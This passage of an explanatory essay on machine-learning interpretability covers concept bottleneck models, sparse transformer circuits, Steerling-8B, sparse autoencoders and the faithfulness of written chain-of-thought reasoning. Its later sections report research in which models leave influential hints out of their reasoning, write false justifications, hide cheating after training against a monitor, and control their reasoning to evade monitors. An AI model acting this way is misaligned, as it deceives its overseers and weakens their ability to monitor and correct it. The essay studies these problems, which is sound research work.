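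Suppose two equally common species both have curved beaks. The true answer is "yes" for both, so it cannot help to tell them apart. If the model always gives one species a score of 0.91 and the other 0.97, the label part can separate them perfectly, while the user sees only that both have curved beaks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

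I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

where I is the measure of information used earlier for pairs of features. In the beak example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages this excess over all concepts. A standard concept model scored 0.052, and a variant that represents uncertainty about its concepts scored 0.108. Another variant scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, and can do so without leaking information through them. A low score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The estimate also depends on the classifier used to make it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found XGBoost the most reliable of the classifiers it tested, mainly on artificial data.

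In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well the true concepts alone can identify birds. They trained classifiers on the workers' answers for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of concept models is commonly over 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the answers contain mistakes and a photograph can show degrees of a feature that "yes" or "no" leaves out. But the difference is too large to attribute to the concepts without further tests.

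Koh and colleagues' majority labels probably explain much of it. Their models agreed with those labels about 97% of the time, but Saralajew and colleagues found that the labels match the workers' answers for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Even if some of the mismatches are workers' mistakes, a model that described only what is visible could hardly reach 97%. A model can reach that figure by recognising the species and filling in its typical features, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of view.

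Rounding each score to yes or no would stop the leak in the beak example, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. Rounding does not solve the problem on CUB. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 species a different code, and the model has 112, so the combined answers can still identify the species. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a standard concept model trained on the majority labels, a simple classifier could still identify 68.5% of the birds from the rounded scores, compared with 69.0% before rounding.

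Some models also use information that their displayed concept scores leave out. A concept embedding model stores a list of numbers for each concept but shows the user a single score. One such model identified bird species with 76.9% accuracy, but Saralajew and colleagues could recover only 69.7% accuracy from the displayed scores. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user who checked the scores would have missed the reason for the change.

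Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and correctable. This is a reasonable defence of leakage in a birdwatching app, but a much weaker one when a doctor relies on the displayed concepts to decide whether to accept a diagnosis.

### Versions built on large pretrained models

Recent versions start from large vision models already trained on huge image collections, such as DINOv2 or CLIP. Developers often leave that model unchanged and train only a small, readable part on top. A language model can list concepts for each category, and a model like CLIP, which matches pictures with text, can score how well a picture fits each concept, so nobody has to label the concepts in each picture by hand.

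*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compare concept models with the same vision model without concepts. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) uses unnamed features instead of named concepts. Its own black-box baseline scored 87.9% on birds, but the table uses the higher figure of 89.6%, which *Tell me why* (2025) cites from DINOv2's developers.

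| Task | Vision model | Black box | Readable version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 87.1% | 85.7% | *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
| Birds | SigLIP2 | 83.7% | 77.8% | *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* |
| Birds | DINOv2 | 89.6% | 88.3% | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Places | ResNet-50 | 47.3% | 35.4% | Tapli and colleagues |

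On ImageNet, the standard test of recognising everyday objects, the gap has nearly closed. It was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for all four vision models in the first study, although 1.4 points still means 140 more mistakes per 10,000 pictures. On birds, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.9 points in the same study. The 12-point gap on Places, where the task is to name the type of scene, comes from an older and weaker vision model.

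These figures count only correct labels, and a concept model can predict labels well with meaningless concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. A common type of concept model still scored over 85% on the 100 ImageNet categories. Given enough concepts, their names don't affect accuracy, because the model's two tables of weights act as one. If x is the vision model's output, the concept scores are W₁x and the label scores are W₂(W₁x). Multiplying the two tables gives a single table W, so the model computes Wx, as a black box with no concepts would.

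Adding a non-linear step between x and the concepts prevents this shortcut. With the step added, using random words as concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 points, as should happen if the concepts matter. The step also made models with sensible concepts less accurate, but Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training these models to imitate the black box. They caution that the models still need to be tested for leakage.

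Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that random concepts can preserve nearly all the information in a vision model's output, so if the part of the model that predicts the label is sufficiently flexible, it can reconstruct that information. Automatic labels add another risk. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the labelling model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept model will learn to confuse them.

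Zimmermann and colleagues avoid wrong names by leaving their model's features unnamed. The model uses 50 features, five for each species, and each feature comes with a heat map. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features. The fifth feature for Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart. About 95% of the activity in the heat maps falls on or right beside the bird. That is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between automatic scores of this kind and how people responded to heat maps.

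The location where a feature lights up may also be misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that their method loses accuracy when the numbers for each patch contain little information about the rest of the picture. If so, the value of a feature that lights up on the beak may depend partly on the tail.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much ruling this out reduces accuracy. A simple classifier identified 72% of the birds from concept scores that could each draw on the whole photograph, but only 43% when each score was limited to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Even with this limit, a model trained on the majority labels often used the head as evidence for features elsewhere. For features of the body, its strongest response was near the body only 18% of the time. Training on labels for each photograph raised this to 46%, but the classifier then identified only 25% of the birds.

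On bird images, the models that lost little accuracy have explanations that nobody has shown to be faithful, and the stricter model lost far more. Some of that loss comes from poor concepts rather than a limit on interpretable models, since even the workers' own answers allow only about 37% accuracy. Knee X-rays are more promising because radiologists already grade them by a short list of visible signs. But Koh and colleagues did not test whether each sign's score depended on the right part of the knee, and a hospital would need to check that before trusting the explanation.

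## Language models: readable networks and written reasoning

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be opaque in all three of Burrell's senses. Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can examine them only by agreement. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed such agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. The assessors get access to some saved versions of its models, its source code and its training data. OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to leave confidential information out of its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This arrangement resembles Pasquale's trusted auditor, except that the inspected company can influence what the public reads.

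Expertise is also scarce, because interpreting these networks takes more than knowing how to program. But the main obstacle is scale. Reading the 8 billion weights in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B model at one per second would take about 250 years, compared with half an hour for those in Burrell's digit reader. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of ordinary training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

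### Predicting the next token

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text itself contains the right answer. The loss for one prediction is

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 1.39 if it gave 0.25. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text not used in training, and a lower average means better predictions. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

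Researchers who study readable language models usually use this average instead of accuracy or AUC. Small differences matter, since a rise of 0.1 means the model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability. But the loss counts every token equally, so two models with the same loss may perform differently on a particular task, such as arithmetic.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

In the digit reader, one node could respond to half a loop plus a bar because other nodes supplied the information it missed. Researchers suspect that language models mix concepts in a similar way, representing more concepts than they have neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage this mixing by allowing each neuron only a few connections.

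The OpenAI team trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the part of the network that did each task, which they call a circuit. Their pruning program can switch off any node (a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers) by freezing it at its average value. The program searches for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

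### How one model closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, as long as they close it with the same kind they opened it with. The circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to opening quotation marks. The first is positive for both kinds. The second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
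2. A later part of the network, called an attention head, copies information from earlier tokens to the latest one. The first neuron determines which token it copies from, and the second determines what it copies.
3. A positive copied value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

An attention head gives each earlier token a share proportional to e^(query × key), where the query comes from the latest token and the key from the earlier one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that query × key is 8 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for 19 other tokens. The opening mark's share is e⁸ / (e⁸ + 19), or about 99%. If the second neuron gives +1 for a double quotation mark, the head copies about +0.99, and the model closes the string correctly.

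The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit, and did much worse when they froze only the circuit. The circuit's main components have just 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that this task uses, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 100 tokens, the average falls to 0.02, and the model closes only one.

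After reading the circuit, the researchers predicted this mistake, and the full model failed on long lists. They also made it fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. They could see the fault in the calculation itself, whereas the doctors who questioned the asthma rule needed to know about asthma. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so studying a readable model can expose faults in an unreadable one.

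### The computing cost of sparsity

Across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. Sparse models can therefore predict as well as ordinary ones, but training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as for ordinary models of similar ability. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a higher loss to use a sparse model.

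Better software could reduce this inefficiency but probably not remove it. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that these sparse models will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, so they do not propose building the most capable models this way.

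If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network without adding non-zero weights improves both sides of this trade-off, because training has more places to put those weights. But the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a small fraction of the 8 billion in Steerling-8B.

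The evidence that these models are understandable is also narrow. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. If a larger model had a million such behaviours, one person working 250 days a year would need about 4,000 years to interpret them at that rate. Automated tools might help, but complex behaviour may not have a simple description.

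The circuits are not completely faithful either. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another piece of code, rather than with its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives the approach some independent support. It tested single weights instead of whole circuits and found that many of the non-zero weights had an understandable role, which was not true of ordinary models.

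### Language models built around named concepts

Another approach leaves most of the network dense and makes only its last step readable, as concept bottleneck models do for images. In December 2025, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo announced in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that they had built such a language model "without sacrificing performance". Their company, Guide Labs, released Steerling-8B two months later.

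Just before the model predicts a token, it splits its internal state into three parts: known concepts, which have names; unknown concepts, which it learned without names; and a remainder. The score for each possible token is then an exact sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "cream" is 6.0, of which "dessert" contributes 2.5, "shopping" 0.5, the unknown concepts 2.8 and the remainder 0.2. A user can see that "dessert" mattered more than "shopping", and can turn either concept up or down to change what the model writes.

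Nobody could label enough text by hand, so Guide Labs built a program that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a check in which people saw the words most typical of a concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their judgements and rated 17% as incoherent or noisy. In a second check of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words on a scale from 1 to 5. The program's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. The names are reasonable for many concepts, but a name can fit a concept's typical words without describing everything that affects the concept's score. Concept scores can leak other information here, as they do in bird recognition.

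Guide Labs also measures how much of each prediction passes through concepts, but it includes unknown concepts as well as named ones. In the example, this measure would be 5.8 / 6.0, or 97%, although the named concepts supply only half of the score. Even if they supplied all of it, a large dense network would still determine which concepts are active.

Steerling-8B can also show which input words mattered by removing them and recalculating. SHAP has trouble with this step on tables, but Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so its training included inputs with gaps. A third kind of explanation retrieves training text that resembles the output, but that text did not necessarily cause the output.

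### The gap to ordinary language models

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The later *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports an average benchmark score within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used roughly two to 16 times as much computing. This is impressive, but the comparison models come from other developers who used different data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concepts.

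A fairer test compared the same networks trained with and without the concept step, at several sizes and on the same data. Guide Labs concludes that the concepts impose a small handicap that stays fixed as models grow. This is partly because the list of concepts stays the same length, so it takes up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

The forecast is uncertain because the smallest concept models are at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the curve of improvement look steeper than it is. Extended to unlimited computing, the fitted curves give a loss of 1.193 for one kind of model with concepts and 1.857 without them. Taken literally, this would mean that named concepts eventually make predictions much better, which is hard to believe. Steerling-8B also used around 200 times as much computing as the largest models in the test, by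 a standard estimate. The curves predicted its loss to within 0.11, which supports their use for concept models, but a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained in the same way, would better measure how much the concepts worsen predictions.

### Reading a finished network

Most large models have neither sparse weights nor named concepts, so researchers try to interpret them after training. Sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire used on the Alzheimer's model, translate a network's internal activity into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. If x is the activity at one point in the network, the autoencoder computes features f from x and then a reconstruction x̂ from f. A typical version learns by reducing

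(difference between x and x̂)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature and try to name the feature. For example, a feature might respond to legal language or to mistakes in computer code.

Researchers can measure what the translation loses by replacing x with x̂ and letting the network continue. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using 16 million features. The predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Users don't have to accept this loss, since the original model still produces the answers. But the loss shows that the features leave out part of what GPT-4 uses, which fits Rudin's argument that a readable copy of a black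 box must differ from it somewhere.

Circuit tracing goes further by connecting features into a diagram of how the model got from a particular prompt (the text a user enters) to its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used it on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method can sometimes reveal how a model did something, but an auditor could not rely on it to explain a specific decision.

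Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, the tracing method doesn't fully explain why an attention head looks at one token rather than another, a step that is clear in the string circuit. Second, the connections between features are too noisy to read across all prompts at once, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately. An earlier method built circuits from autoencoder features, but the circuits had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues also warn that a circuit of this kind may partly reflect the translation rather than the model.

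Researchers have tried to connect the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their layers. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark from double to single and passed the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. If the method works for larger models, researchers could use it to study a narrow area of behaviour, such as deception, without making the whole model sparse.

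### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning is much easier to read than a diagram of features and requires no special training to follow. Unlike a post hoc explanation, it can be part of the calculation, because the model uses its earlier steps as input when it generates later ones. But the model also calculates inside its layers, so the written steps may not include everything that influenced the answer.

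In April 2025, Anthropic added hints to exam questions to test whether models would mention them in their written reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and left out the hint.

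The other 75% of the explanations were not necessarily false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. A planted hint is also an unusual influence, so the test is weak evidence of how complete written reasoning is on ordinary questions. Still, it shows that readers cannot assume the stated reasons are the only ones, or even the main ones. A lender that copied its reasons for refusing a loan from such an explanation could easily omit the most important factor.

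Some researchers expected written reasoning to be more reliable on problems too hard for a model to solve without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that their written reasoning could be unreliable on these problems too. A plausible explanation is that a model may need to write down a calculation but not its reason for choosing that method.

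A model's written reasoning can help catch bad behaviour even when it is incomplete, because one revealing sentence may be enough. Companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and answers. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed several ways to measure how well such monitoring works. In one, they change something in the input and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) stresses that the result depends on the monitor as well as on the model that wrote the reasoning.

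Seeing a model's reasoning does not always help a monitor catch violations. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified.

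Secrecy also limits such tests. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from one family may share blind spots, which would make them poor monitors of one another.

### Better predictions, less written reasoning

A stronger language model can do more of its work inside its layers, much as a person who is good at arithmetic can work out 17 × 24 without paper. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning that they predicted text better, were better at solving problems without written reasoning.

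This trade-off differs from the one in tabular data about patients or borrowers because improving a language model's basic measure of performance makes its written explanation less necessary, and so possibly less informative. This can happen even if nobody chooses an unreadable model.

Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control what their written reasoning shows when instructed to. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase this control. The researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

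The study treats both abilities as imperfect signs of the problem, since a model may be able to solve a puzzle without notes, or to disguise its reasoning, and still not do so. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some trials the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar general conclusion from pre-release tests, namely that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

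A network's design, like better pretraining, can improve a model's unwritten reasoning. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, describes experts' alarm at a method that OpenAI used in part of its Astra model. The method, recurrent depth, passes information through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. This allows more calculation without more layers, but none of the extra steps appears as text. Wang and colleagues also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning.

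### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Developers can preserve written reasoning partly by not grading it during training. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to hide its plans while still carrying them out. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites an experiment in which training against a monitor encouraged models to conceal cheating on tasks. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning. It has accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, and its analyses found no clear harm, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The policy gives up a convenient way to correct bad reasoning, but it requires no extra computing.

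A second option is to use a smaller model and let it write more. According to Инк's summary of earlier OpenAI research, a relatively small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes less. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing for the same result. Suppose the small model costs $1 per million tokens and writes 10,000 tokens per answer, while the large one costs $4 per million and writes 1,000. A million answers would cost $10,000 from the small model and $4,000 from the large one. As with sparse networks, a readable explanation requires more computing rather than causing more errors. The longer text also takes more time to produce, which matters to a company with millions of users.

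Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it did can also give a monitor more information. This requires extra computing only for the cases someone decides to check, but the answers may be no more faithful than the original reasoning.

Developers can also train models to reveal more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that largely restored the usefulness of written reasoning in models whose reasoning earlier training had damaged, for example by compressing it or by rewarding models for satisfying a monitor. Applied to undamaged models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It also aims to preserve the model's other abilities, and if it does so in the most capable models, the decline that Wang and colleagues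 expect is avoidable. But even when a monitor predicts behaviour correctly, the written reasoning may not give the real reasons for it. A model could reliably write "this request looks dangerous" before refusing, even if something else in the request had triggered the refusal.
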